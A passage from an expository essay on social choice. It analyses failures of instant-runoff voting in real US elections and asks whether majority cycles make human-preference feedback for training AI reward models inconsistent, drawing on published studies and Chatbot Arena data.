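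In Alaska's special election, Begich had 28.5% of the first choices and beat Peltola head to head. If Peltola had taken 5,165 ballots from Palin, her total would have risen to 80,964, well short of the 94,292 needed for a majority, so the count would have gone on to a final round against Begich.

Many Alaskans ranked only one candidate, and the theorem assumes that nobody does. The 25% threshold still applies to such ballots, because the first round counts all of them. But meeting both conditions no longer guarantees a failure, since a ballot that names only Y doesn't transfer to Z when Y is eliminated. The table applies the conditions to the last three candidates in five American vote counts.

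| | Eliminated candidate | Share of first choices | Against the eventual winner | Upward failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierce County 2008 | Goings | 26.9% | Loses by about 14,500 | No |
| Burlington 2009 | Montroll | 28.9% | Wins by 590 | Yes |
| San Francisco District 7, 2020 | Nguyen | 29.6% | Loses by 2,718 | No |
| Minneapolis Ward 2, 2021 | Gordon | 31.4% | Wins by 73 | Yes |
| Alaska, August 2022 | Begich | 28.5% | Wins by 8,430 | Yes |

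All five contests were close enough for an upward failure, but two did not have one because the winner would also have beaten the eliminated candidate. Graham-Squire and McCune published these ballots because each count had some defect, so the five are not a representative sample.

Downward failures have a different threshold. Let Y now be the winner and X the losing finalist, who would win by dropping on some ballots. To put Y last, X must lose just over y − z first choices to Z and still have more than Y. That requires x − (y − z) > y, or y < n/3, so Y must start with less than a third of the first choices. There must also be enough ballots that rank X first and Z second, and X must still beat Z afterwards. Miller shows that this last condition holds when fewer than n/2 − y voters rank Y first and Z second. Z needs only a sixth of the first choices, so downward failures can occur in somewhat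 less even contests.

The San Francisco race meets all of these conditions. Melgar won with 31.8% of the first choices, and 5,708 of her voters ranked Nguyen second, under the limit of 6,661. That would have been a comfortable margin if every ballot had ranked all the candidates, but many named only one, and Engardio's paradoxical victory was by six votes.

Miller also shows that when preferences are single-peaked, downward failures are impossible, and upward failures are possible exactly when the contest is close and the centrist is eliminated. So an electorate that fits perfectly on a left–right line cannot produce cycles, but it can still produce upward failures through the centre squeeze.

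### Failure rates in close contests

The conditions show where failures can occur but not how often. To estimate their frequency, Miller generated three sets of 256,000 random profiles. Each candidate averages a third of the first choices in every set, but the sets differ in how far individual elections stray from an even split. He also generated single-peaked profiles, including some with a weak centrist and some with a weak candidate at one end.

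He then examined 2,642 English constituency contests from the general elections of 1992 to 2010. These used single-choice voting, so he treated each vote as a first choice and assigned second choices in the proportions found in national surveys. About 60% of the contests had a majority winner, and the third party reached a quarter of the vote in only 112. Those 112 included all 45 vulnerable profiles, 37 upward and eight downward.

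In *Instant Runoff Voting's Startling Rate of Failure* (2009), Joseph Ornstein used a spatial model, in which voters and candidates have positions on a map of opinion and voters prefer the nearest candidate. He placed 100 voters and three candidates on a two-dimensional map and ran 10,000 elections in each trial, varying how the voters clustered and how the candidates' positions arose. The table includes his lowest and highest rates for close contests, those where all three candidates have more than a quarter of the first choices.

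| Source of the profiles | Close contests | Upward failures, all contests | Upward failures, close contests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller, random, usually near an even split | 98.2% | 31.2% | 31.8% |
| Miller, random, more varied | 69.0% | 16.4% | 23.8% |
| Miller, random, most varied | 48.3% | 10.2% | 21.2% |
| Miller, single-peaked, equal candidates | 69.1% | 23.0% | 33.3% |
| Miller, single-peaked, weak centrist | 13.2% | 10.6% | 80.5% |
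| Miller, single-peaked, weak candidate at one end | 13.2% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| Miller, English constituencies | 4.2% | 1.4% | 33.0% |
| Ornstein, centrist voters, random candidates | 5.8% | 0.8% | 13.8% |
| Ornstein, several clusters, two major parties and a third | 25.9% | 11.5% | 44.5% |

Comparing the English contests with the most varied random set supports Miller's argument well. The random set's overall rate is seven times the English rate, but in close contests the English rate is higher. England's overall rate is low mainly because few of its contests are close. Among close contests, the risk also rises with closeness. Counting failures in either direction, about 28% of contests were vulnerable where the third party had 25% or 26% of the vote, compared with nine of 11 where it had 29% or 30%.

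Ornstein later developed his model with the mathematician Robert Norman, letting the candidates change position in response to hypothetical polls. Nagel (2013) reports in *Comments on Ornstein and Norman* that their rate of upward failure ranged from 0.7% to 51%, depending on how the voters were distributed and how long the candidates kept adapting. Miller quotes a range of 15% to 51% for close contests alone. Cycles were very rare in these simulations, so nearly all of the failures came from eliminating a Condorcet winner. The low rate of cycles in real elections therefore does not protect against upward failures.

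Failure rates vary widely even among close contests. In Miller's single-peaked profiles, the rate ranges from 9.5% to 80.5%, depending on whether the weak candidate is at one end or in the middle. Second choices matter just as much. Under impartial culture, where every ranking is equally likely for every voter, any large election is almost a three-way tie, yet Miller cites a simulation in which only 12.16% of profiles were vulnerable to an upward failure. The rate in his own closest random profiles is about 45%. It is higher because he lets second choices vary much more than first choices in those profiles, so the eliminated candidate would have beaten the winner about half the time.

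The English estimates have the same weakness. The share of close contests vulnerable to some failure is 40% if second choices follow the surveys, 13% if they are random, and 51% if they are strictly single-peaked. Miller also had to apply the national pattern to every constituency. And people who expected their favourite party to finish third may have voted for another one, so some recorded votes may not be true first choices.

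About 3.5% of the English contests without a first-round majority were vulnerable to an upward failure. Graham-Squire and McCune also left out contests with a first-round majority, and at the English rate, their 182 American elections would include about six vulnerable ones. They found three, but with numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance, and their programs can miss failures. The American record is therefore compatible with a high risk in close contests, although a proper test would need the first-choice shares in all 182 elections.

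### Burlington, Minneapolis and Oakland

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by IRV in 2009. After two minor candidates were eliminated, the Republican Kurt Wright had 3,297 votes, the Progressive incumbent Bob Kiss 2,982 and the Democrat Andy Montroll 2,554. Montroll's elimination moved 1,332 ballots to Kiss and 767 to Wright, and Kiss won by 4,314 to 4,064. But head to head, Montroll would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668. Ornstein points out that both margins are larger than Kiss's over Wright. Single-choice voting would probably have elected Wright, so each of the three had a claim to victory under some familiar standard.

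As in Alaska, the second choices of the losing finalist's voters would have decided the outcome. Wright's supporters preferred Montroll to Kiss by 1,513 to 495, with 1,289 naming neither, but IRV never used those preferences because Wright stayed in until the final round. Ornstein constructs an upward failure by moving 753 of Wright's ballots to Kiss. This leaves Wright with 2,544 votes, ten fewer than Montroll, so Wright is eliminated and Montroll beats Kiss by 4,067 to 3,930. Burlington repealed IRV after the election.

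The Minneapolis cycle is an even closer case. When three candidates were left in the Ward 2 race, each had between 31% and 37% of the votes. The next table shows what would have happened if some of Arab's supporters had ranked the candidates differently. In the second column of figures, 456 of those supporters who ranked Worlobah second rank Worlobah first instead. In the third, 80 who ranked Gordon second rank Gordon first instead.

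| | Actual count | 456 voters raise Worlobah above Arab | 80 voters lower Arab below Gordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arab, votes with three left | 3,236 | 2,780 | 3,156 |
| Worlobah, votes with three left | 2,879 | 3,335 | 2,879 |
| Gordon, votes with three left | 2,800 | 2,800 | 2,880 |
| Next out | Gordon | Arab | Worlobah |
| Final round | Worlobah 4,056, Arab 4,037 | Gordon 3,708, Worlobah 3,635 | Arab 4,244, Gordon 4,179 |

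Worlobah won but would have lost with 456 more votes, and Arab, the runner-up, would have won with 80 fewer, which is less than 1% of the ballots. Miller calls this combination double monotonicity failure and shows that, with three candidates and complete ballots, it can happen only when there is a cycle.

A Condorcet completion method would also have left the result open to dispute. Todd and Volić give the margins in the cycle as 225 for Arab over Gordon, 73 for Gordon over Worlobah and 15 for Worlobah over Arab. (The last margin is 19 in the ballots that Graham-Squire and McCune tabulated.) Minimax elects the candidate whose worst defeat is smallest. If defeats are measured by margin, the winner is Arab, who lost only to Worlobah, and narrowly. Worlobah wins if they are measured by the number of votes for the opponent, because only 3,708 people preferred Gordon to Worlobah, whereas 4,056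 preferred Worlobah to Arab. The two measures can disagree because many voters left candidates unranked. Todd and Volić list Worlobah as the minimax winner, which fits the second measure.

The third case is the 2022 election for the District 4 seat on Oakland's school board. Todd and Volić found that Mike Hutchinson beats Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beats Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beats Hutchinson by 46. IRV eliminated Manigo and elected Hutchinson. Officials first declared Resnick the winner because of an error in the counting procedure, and later announced that Hutchinson had won by 256 votes. As mentioned earlier, the race failed in both directions, so by Miller's conditions Manigo must have had more than a quarter of the first choices and Hutchinson less than a third.

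A few voters could have removed either cycle. If 24 of those who preferred Manigo to Hutchinson had preferred Hutchinson, he would have beaten both rivals. In Minneapolis, Arab would have beaten both rivals if ten voters had switched their preference from Worlobah to Arab. However, an election in which a similarly small switch would have created a cycle is recorded as having none.

### Paradoxes from ordinary campaigning

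Graham-Squire and McCune argue that voters could hardly ever exploit these failures, but voters could still trigger one by accident. Miller imagines a candidate who leads in the polls and makes a last effort to win people over. More voters then rank the candidate first, and the candidate loses, even though no one voted insincerely or tried to manipulate the result. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* makes the same point and lists endorsements, debates, advertisements and scandals among the things that could move the necessary votes.

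The required shifts are not always large. Peltola would have had to gain about 2.7% of all ballots in Alaska, Worlobah about 4.9% in Minneapolis, and Kiss 8.4% in Burlington. But the new supporters have to come from the other finalist, since winning over the eliminated candidate's voters would not change who reaches the final. In a centre squeeze, the other finalist is at the opposite end of the spectrum, and few of that candidate's voters are likely to switch easily. Only 3,659 of Palin's voters ranked Peltola second, fewer than Peltola needed. The Minneapolis shift is easier to imagine, because 756 of Arab's voters already ranked Worlobah second and only 437 of them would have had to switch.

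A campaign could also change the order of elimination by discouraging the other finalist's supporters from voting, rather than converting them. Either kind of reversal would normally go unnoticed, but Miller describes a recount as an exception. Suppose officials in a city like Burlington first report 45% for the Progressive, 28% for the Republican and 27% for the Democrat, and declare the Progressive elected. They then find that 2% of the vote credited to the Republican belonged to the Progressive. The correction puts the Republican last, so the Democrat reaches the final and wins. Officials then have to explain that the Progressive lost because of a correction that added to the Progressive's votes.

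### Polarised electorates

One might expect polarisation to make these outcomes more common, since an electorate with two large camps gives few first choices to anyone in between. In *Beyond the Spoiler Effect*, Atkinson, Foley and Ganz (2024) take Alaska as a warning that IRV may not reduce polarisation as its supporters hope. Their survey-based model, mentioned earlier, places each state's voters on a line according to how strongly they identify with either party, then draws four of them at random as candidates. In this model, Condorcet methods elect more moderate winners than IRV does.

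McCune and colleagues rebuilt the model in 2026, replacing the survey question about party with one about ideology. They simulated 100,000 elections for each state and the District of Columbia under several assumptions about voters. With two large camps on a line one unit long and every voter ranking all the candidates, the IRV winner was on average 0.142 from the median voter, 40.6% farther than the Condorcet winner at 0.101. When voters ranked only candidates reasonably close to them, the distances were 0.148 and 0.144, and the gap shrank to 2.8%. Adding abstention and uncertainty about the candidates' positions raised the gap to 5.8%.

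The gap closed mostly because the Condorcet winners became less moderate, while IRV's winners hardly moved when the ballots got shorter. A centrist's strength is being many people's second choice, and a Condorcet method cannot count second choices that voters leave off their ballots. Short ballots therefore make IRV look better by Condorcet's standard without making its winners more representative. This could partly explain why Condorcet failures are rare on real ballots. McCune and colleagues calculate that Peltola would have been the Condorcet winner in Alaska if about 8,500 more of Palin's supporters had ranked only Palin. The voters' opinions and the elected candidate would have been the same, but the election would not have counted as a Condorcet failure.

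The two methods can also elect different winners even when their average distances are similar. In one set of four-candidate simulations for Michigan, with all the realistic features included, they disagreed in about 35% of elections. One tended to favour moderates to the left and the other moderates to the right. That rate of disagreement is far higher than any in the record of real elections, as one would expect when candidates are drawn at random and no party has narrowed the field.

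McCune and Wilson varied how polarised the voters were. In one-dimensional simulations with complete ballots and a single central cluster of voters, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score 1.7% of the time. The rate rose to 8.9% with two equal, well-separated clusters, and to 12.1% when voters were divided this way on two separate issues. The typical cause was a centre squeeze. But with a 60–40 split between the two clusters on one issue, the rate was again about 1.7%. Polarisation is thus most likely to produce this outcome when the camps are evenly matched, which is close to Miller's point about lopsided contests.

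McCune and Wilson found one such winner in real ballots from 401 American elections, after filling in missing rankings proportionally. They also identify two cases besides Burlington and Alaska in which IRV did not elect the Condorcet winner: the 2021 mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a 2021 city council election in Moab, Utah. The Moab election filled more than one seat, so it does not belong in a count of single-winner failures.

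### Why close three-way contests are uncommon

Defenders of IRV can accept the mathematics and reply that close three-way contests are unusual. Nagel argues that they are much more common in simulations than in politics, because real elections tend to come down to two serious candidates. IRV works well when a third candidate has only a few percent of the vote, and under Miller's conditions, an upward failure is impossible in such a contest.

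He also objects to judging IRV in isolation, since every method has defects. With three candidates and fixed preferences, a conventional runoff between the top two gives the same result as IRV, so it has the same monotonicity failures. Single-choice voting can even elect the Condorcet loser, and it also performs badly when three candidates have a serious chance. These comparisons are a good reason not to replace IRV with either method, but they are less useful to someone who could just as easily use a Condorcet completion method, which would have elected Begich and Montroll.

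The rejoinder is that two-way contests are a product of party politics rather than of disagreement itself. Party primaries usually leave each party with one candidate, party discipline discourages others from running, and supporters of small parties learn not to waste their votes. The known failures happened where these pressures had not fully narrowed the field. Alaska's primary had let two Republicans through, and Burlington had three competitive parties. In Minneapolis, the last three candidates were a Democrat, a Green and a democratic socialist. Oakland's school board race was nonpartisan.

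IRV may also weaken the sorting. If voting for a third candidate no longer risks wasting a vote, more such candidates should run. Miller argues that IRV would therefore produce more of the close three-way contests in which it is most likely to fail. Nagel accepts this possibility and advises IRV's supporters to be cautious about claiming that monotonicity failures will always be rare. Neither shows how large the effect would be. American cities have used IRV for two decades without close three-way finishes becoming routine, but most of them still have strong parties or one dominant party.

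A company choosing among three versions of a chatbot's policy, or a group of governments choosing among three proposals, may have no equivalent of a primary. If one option is a compromise between the other two, it can easily be most people's second choice and few people's first. Whether IRV eliminates it then depends on how the first choices divide. A low failure rate in elections that parties have already narrowed to two serious candidates is little evidence of how first choices would divide without that narrowing.

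## The case that majority cycles are almost certain in feedback on AI responses

An election usually has a handful of candidates and thousands of voters. In feedback on AI responses, often only a few people judge the answers, but a chatbot can answer the same question in countless ways. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) argue that majority cycles are almost certain under these conditions. If their conclusion applies to real feedback, AI developers can't assume cycles will be rare just because they are rare in elections.

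The argument is about reward models. To train a chatbot, developers commonly pay people (annotators) to compare its responses. The developers use the comparisons to build a reward model, which gives each response one score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly.

Liu and colleagues require only that when a majority of annotators prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score, by any amount. A cycle makes this impossible, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Without cycles or ties, the majority preferences put all the responses in one order, so a reward model can represent them by scoring the responses in that order. Whenever there is a longer cycle, there is also a cycle of three responses, so it is enough to look for those.

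### From three responses to a thousand

The simplest way to estimate how often cycles occur is to assume impartial culture, where each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. Three options can be ranked in six ways, so three voters can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. A cycle arises only if the voters hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or the reverse set ACB, CBA and BAC. Each set can be divided among the three voters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 profiles, or 5.6%, contain a cycle.

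More options make a cycle much more likely. For example, 100 options can be divided into 33 groups of three, with one left over. Under impartial culture, a voter's ranking within one group is independent of their ranking within another, and each group has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle. The chance that none of the 33 has one is (17/18)^33, or about 15%. Cycles can also span groups, so the chance of a cycle somewhere is at least about 85%. Each additional group multiplies the chance of having no cycle within any group by 17/18, so the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as options are added.

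The chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls more slowly. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's Conjectures on Condorcet Winner Probabilities for Odd Electorates*, use an exact formula for this chance under impartial culture. They prove that with an odd number of voters, each extra option lowers the chance, and so does each extra pair of voters if there are at least three options. The table applies the formula to three voters. The last column gives the higher of two figures, one from the argument from separate groups and the other from the fact that, without ties, there is always a cycle when no Condorcet winner exists.

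| Options | Chance of a Condorcet winner | Chance of a cycle somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94.4% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 67.6% | at least 32% |
| 100 | 25.8% | at least 85% |
| 1,000 | 8.6% | over 99.999% |

Liu and colleagues show that with n responses and m annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner shrinks in proportion to n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉), apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is m/2 rounded up. With three annotators, the exponent is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2, so the chance falls roughly as one over the square root of n, and 100 times as many responses make a Condorcet winner about a tenth as likely. With five annotators, the exponent is −2/3, and it approaches −1 as the number of annotators grows through odd values. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, had already proved this rate for impartial culture with an odd number of voters.

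Liu and colleagues' main advance is to drop the assumption that all rankings are equally likely. In their model, each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks each later choice from the remaining responses in the same way. Equal weights give impartial culture. If the weights are unequal but stay between two fixed bounds, the probability of a cycle still approaches one exponentially and the probability of a Condorcet winner still falls at the same rate. The result about Condorcet winners holds even if some annotators have arbitrary preferences.

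Even a clear favourite would not prevent this. Suppose each of three annotators has a 90% chance of preferring the favourite to any one of 1,000 other responses. Each annotator will then rank an average of 100 rivals above the favourite. They won't all pick the same 100, but on average 28 rivals will be preferred by at least two of the three annotators and so beat the favourite by majority vote.

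### Small panels and large populations

The favourite is vulnerable because the panel has only three annotators. With 25, the chance that any of the 1,000 rivals beats it is less than one in 5,000. The theorem still applies to a panel of 25, because it fixes the number of annotators and lets the number of responses grow without limit, but it would take vastly more responses to put the favourite in danger. Liu and colleagues defend this set-up by arguing that the number of annotators is finite, while the number of responses a model can generate is effectively infinite.

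In their model, cycles arise only because there are few annotators, unless some responses have exactly equal weights. The chance that a random person prefers response i to response j is the weight of i divided by the combined weight of i and j, which is above one half whenever i has the larger weight. If the whole population voted, every majority would therefore follow the order of the weights, and a reward model could represent all of them. The cycles that are almost certain under the theorem are thus a kind of sampling error, in which a small panel doesn't reproduce the consistent majority preferences of the population it came from.

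Whether that is a serious objection depends on whose preferences count. A developer that hires five annotators to represent millions of users wants to know what the users prefer, and can reduce the error by hiring more annotators. But five companies ranking proposals for themselves don't represent a larger population, so a cycle among them is a real conflict.

Impartial culture is a special case because every pairwise vote in the population is an exact tie. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, point out that a sample with an odd number of voters can never reproduce this, however large, because each of its pairwise votes must have a winner. Adding voters therefore doesn't make cycles less likely, and with three options it raises the chance of one from 5.6% with three voters towards a limit of 8.8%, by the formula in *Probability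 of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025).

Even a small shared tendency can make cycles rare in large groups. Suppose 52% of a population prefers A to B. In a random group of 101 people, the majority will prefer B about a third of the time. In a group of 1,001 this happens about 10% of the time, and in a group of 10,001 about three times in 100,000. If the population has a consistent order, with at least 52% agreeing with it on every pair, a cycle requires at least one majority to go against that order, so large groups almost never have one. A large group will still have cycles if the population's own preferences are cyclic, but the election surveys described earlier found almost no such populations.

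Regenwetter and colleagues tested this by drawing 10,000 random groups of each size from election surveys in the United States, Germany and France. They compared each group's majority preferences among three candidates or parties with those of the whole survey. In groups of three people from a 1976 German survey, cycles occurred 2% of the time, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. In groups of 20 from a 1996 American survey, they occurred less than 1% of the time.

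The groups were much more likely to have a consistent but wrong majority ranking than a cycle. The groups of 20 Americans picked a different winner from the full survey about 13% of the time, and the groups of three Germans did so 52% of the time. Even groups of 2,000 from the German survey found the right winner only 81% of the time, although cycles had essentially vanished. This suggests that, for a developer with a small panel of annotators, cycles are a smaller danger than unrepresentative rankings. The developer can see from a cycle that something is unresolved, but can't tell from a ranking alone whether it is representative.

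### Cycles below the top

A reward model fails Liu and colleagues' test if there is a cycle anywhere, even among responses that nobody would want the chatbot to give. Their example has four responses. The first three form a cycle, with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%, but the fourth beats each of them, with 53%, 52% and 51%. No set of scores can match all six majorities, but a reward model could still give the fourth response the highest score, which is enough for anyone who wants only the best response.

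More generally, Liu and colleagues prove that if no two responses tie, the responses fall into tiers. Each tier contains either a single response or a set of responses linked by a cycle, and every response beats all those in lower tiers. If the top tier has one response, it is the Condorcet winner. A cycle in the top tier leaves no Condorcet winner, and in that case Liu and colleagues prefer training methods that have the chatbot vary its answers at random. A cycle in a lower tier matters less but can still do harm, because training also depends on the scores of mediocre responses.

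Votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and choose the better one, illustrate the difference. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) examined these votes on four tasks: producing text, producing images, interpreting images and searching the web. All four sets of votes had a Condorcet winner, and two also contained cycles. Among eight image generators, which the paper labels A to H, B beat D with 52% of the votes, D beat C with 52%, and C beat B with 51%, but A beat all seven others with 60% to 74%. On the image interpretation task, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet formed a cycle, but Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat all three.

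An older analysis, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), found much the same. It covered 33,000 Arena conversations with 20 models and reported a cycle among three of the weaker ones. Regenwetter and colleagues noticed the same pattern in elections, where the few cycles that researchers had found were mostly among low-ranked options that voters could not easily tell apart.

Some of these narrow cycles may be just noise. *Game Arena* (2026) ran a tournament in which eight AI models played the social deduction game Werewolf. Random samples of 1,000 games contained about two cycles on average, while samples as large as the full data set averaged 0.047, and the full data contained none. These were game results rather than human preferences, but with either kind of data, a modest number of comparisons can easily put the wrong model ahead when two are almost equal.

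The Arena results are also limited because they compare models across many prompts, which averages out much of the disagreement about any one prompt. Liu and colleagues' theorem is about different responses to the same prompt, so testing it requires several people to judge the same set of responses.

### Cycle rates in designers' judgements

Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) made the most direct measurement in *TASTE*. They recruited ten professional graphic designers and divided them into two panels of five. For each prompt, four AI models each produced an image, and every designer on a panel compared all six pairs of images on one criterion. Each of the nine criteria had its own 80 prompts. Zhu and colleagues converted each designer's choices into a ranking, then checked whether the panel's majorities formed a cycle among any three of the four images.

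If every designer had ranked the images at random, 21.1% of prompts would have had a cycle. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew random sets of four items and five people from three other collections: sushi rankings, MovieLens film ratings, and judgements of AI-generated images from the HPSv2 test set. An asterisk marks the criteria whose rates were significantly below chance at the 5% level.

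| Source of the rankings | Sets of four with a cycle |
|---|---|
| Style panel: overall preference | 15.0% |
| Style panel: mood and tone | 12.5% |
| Style panel: visual hierarchy | 8.7%* |
| Style panel: colour harmony | 13.8% |
| Style panel: typography | 7.5%* |
| Description panel: overall preference | 15.0% |
| Description panel: colour accuracy | 11.3%* |
| Description panel: spatial accuracy | 15.0% |
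| Description panel: typography | 6.2%* |
| Sushi | 10.7% |
| MovieLens | 14.6% |
| HPSv2 test images | 6.0% |
| Random rankings | 21.1% |

All nine rates are below chance, although five of the differences are too small to be conclusive with 80 prompts. Together, the nine criteria had cycles on 84 of 720 prompts (11.7%), whereas random rankings would have produced about 152, a difference far too large to be luck. Impartial culture therefore overstates how often cycles occur here by a factor of nearly two.

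But 11.7% is many times the rate in recorded elections, and it comes from sets of only four images. If 100 images for the same prompt behaved like 25 separate sets of four, each with an 11.7% chance of a cycle, at least one set would have a cycle about 95% of the time. This assumes the extra images would be as closely matched as the original four, which came from strong models. If they were, Liu and colleagues would be right that a small panel judging many responses will almost always produce a cycle somewhere.

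Cycles that leave no Condorcet winner must be less common than cycles overall. Under impartial culture, five voters ranking four options have no Condorcet winner 13.9% of the time, according to Kim and Shin's formula. So about a third of the cycles in random rankings involve only the bottom three options and leave a clear winner above them. Zhu and colleagues do not separate the two kinds. If the designers' cycles split the same way, roughly 8% of prompts would have had no Condorcet winner.

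Agreement between the designers was weak. On average, a designer matched the panel's majority only 74% of the time, even with their own vote counted in it, and the panel split three to two on nearly half of all pairs. With more designers, the cycle rate would probably fall, as it does in Regenwetter and colleagues' samples, provided that designers in general lean even slightly toward the same ranking.

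Zhu and colleagues argue that the low cycle rates rule out factions, because factions with incompatible tastes would produce more cycles than chance, while a weak shared preference with a lot of individual variation would produce fewer. The claim about factions is too strong. Three factions with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB would produce many cycles. But if there are only two factions, each with a fixed ranking, the majority in a panel of five always follows the faction with more members on the panel and never cycles, however much the two disagree. So although a low cycle rate is good evidence against random ranking, it doesn't tell us much about whether people agree.

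Papers on training methods often assume that cycles are common. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes them as "often present in heterogeneous human feedback". One data set used to test such methods was built to contain cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) took responses rated on four criteria, such as honesty and helpfulness, and changed the criterion from one pair to the next so that the preferences formed a cycle. Success on this data set shows that a method can learn a cycle, but not how often annotators' majorities contain one.

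The Arena votes suggest that cycles add little to what a single score can predict. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) fitted several statistical models to 1.8 million votes. The standard one, Bradley–Terry, gives each AI model a score and uses the difference between two scores to predict how often one will beat the other. A more flexible method that can represent cycles was almost no better at predicting unseen votes, and was worse on pairs of AI models it had not seen compared. Bradley–Terry did make systematic errors, but not ones that involve cycles. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, although their results against other models implied only 60.3%. An error like this does not create a cycle, because the predicted majority is the wrong size but still favors the right model.

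Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often answer questions without having a settled opinion. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from the data changed the majority's verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Such unstable answers could create a majority cycle that doesn't reflect anyone's considered view, or hide one that does.

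### Near-identical responses and evenly divided opinion

Liu and colleagues' result still holds with unequal weights, partly because of near-ties. If the weights must stay between two fixed bounds, they crowd together as the number of responses grows, so most responses end up with many close competitors. Cycles are most likely when contests are nearly tied. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that if every head-to-head contest under impartial culture is almost tied, the chance of a cycle rises to what it would be if coin flips decided each contest. With three options, that chance is 25%, because two of the eight possible sets of results are cycles.

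Such a cycle hardly matters if the responses are nearly identical. Three versions of an answer that differ by a comma might beat each other in a circle, but the chatbot could give any of them without disappointing anyone. A cycle also matters little when the responses differ but people are content with all of them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) looked at 107 prompts with three annotators each. On 79.4% of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two thirds or more of the annotators.

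Near-copies may also cycle less often than they would if people voted by coin flip. Bakshi and colleagues found that people declared a tie in 44% of votes between versions of the same AI model, against 35% for unrelated models. But when people did choose between versions, their votes were more one-sided than the models' scores predicted, as if the gap between the scores were 37% larger. One explanation is that similar options share most of their features, so people judge them on the few details that differ and tend to agree about those. Bakshi and colleagues studied models, and they leave open whether the result applies to individual responses.

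Annotators can also split almost evenly between very different answers. Two answers to a question about abortion or religion, for example, could split them 51 to 49 because half of them strongly object to each. Liu and colleagues' model treats this like a choice between two near-copies, because it includes only which answer each annotator prefers, not how strongly. A cycle among answers like these would be a serious problem, as would a cycle with large majorities.

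We can learn little about this case from the existing measurements, because they come from images or from models averaged over many prompts, and the responses that annotators usually see are too similar to bring out deep disagreements. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the output of 21 AI models. People varied widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular values, and in whether they preferred an emphasis on security or on self-expression. The models' English responses were nearly all secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, a model asked for four responses produced none that reflected traditional values or an emphasis on security.

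To correct this, Zhang and colleagues prompted a model to write sets of responses that reflect different values, and collected more than 233,000 comparisons of the responses. Of these sets, 2,582 were each judged by at least ten people, which is enough to look for cycles among responses that people disagree about.

Their survey gives one reason to expect few cycles. For each prompt, it offered responses from opposite ends of a scale of values and a balanced one in between, and people's average positions clustered around the middle. If people rank such responses by how close they are to their own position, their preferences are single-peaked, which rules out a majority cycle.

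## The case that majority preference is the wrong standard

Cycles and Condorcet failures are defects only if a group decision should follow the majority's preferences. One can reject that standard, because a rule that always elects the Condorcet winner could still serve conflicting parties badly.

*Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) gives an example with 100 people and three options. Sixty rank A over B over C, and 40 rank B over C over A. A beats each rival by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner. The preferences are single-peaked, so there is no cycle, and IRV elects A in the first round. Graham-Squire and McCune would have left this contest out of their 182 because A has a majority of first choices. But 40 people get their last choice, while electing B would have given everyone their first or second.

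Whether that is a bad result depends on what the group is deciding. If the options are meeting times, A would leave the hall half empty, while most people could probably attend B. If they are ways to settle an armed conflict, A is unlikely to stop the violence. But if they are candidates for president, A may be the better choice, since 60% of the public would keep opposing B.

### Intensity and permanent minorities

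A ranking gives the order of someone's preferences but not their strength. The 60 might barely care whether they get A or B, while A seriously harms the other 40. Or the 60 might care a great deal and the 40 hardly at all. The ballots are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can tell them apart. The Borda rule chooses B both times, in keeping with the preference for compromise that Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

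Losing one vote is easier to accept if different people lose the next one. If the same 60 people vote together on ten questions, the other 40 can lose all ten, even if the Condorcet winner is chosen every time. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, call this majority tyranny and note that constitutional democracies limit the majority's authority in order to protect people from very bad outcomes.

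Such divisions are most likely to last when they follow ethnic or regional lines. *Hidden Consensus*, whose annotators were all Malaysian, cites a 2024 youth survey on the privileges Malaysia gives Malays and indigenous peoples. Nationally, 49% supported the privileges and 48% preferred equal treatment. But 73% of Malay respondents supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians preferred equal treatment. A chatbot that followed the more popular view nationally on a series of such questions could overrule the same people each time.

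### Parties that can walk away

Voters who lose an election still have to obey the law, but companies and states can usually refuse to join an agreement they dislike. One example is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, produced at a meeting on 9 November 2026. The developers that signed it promised to disclose known risks, support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and have a way to shut down their models.

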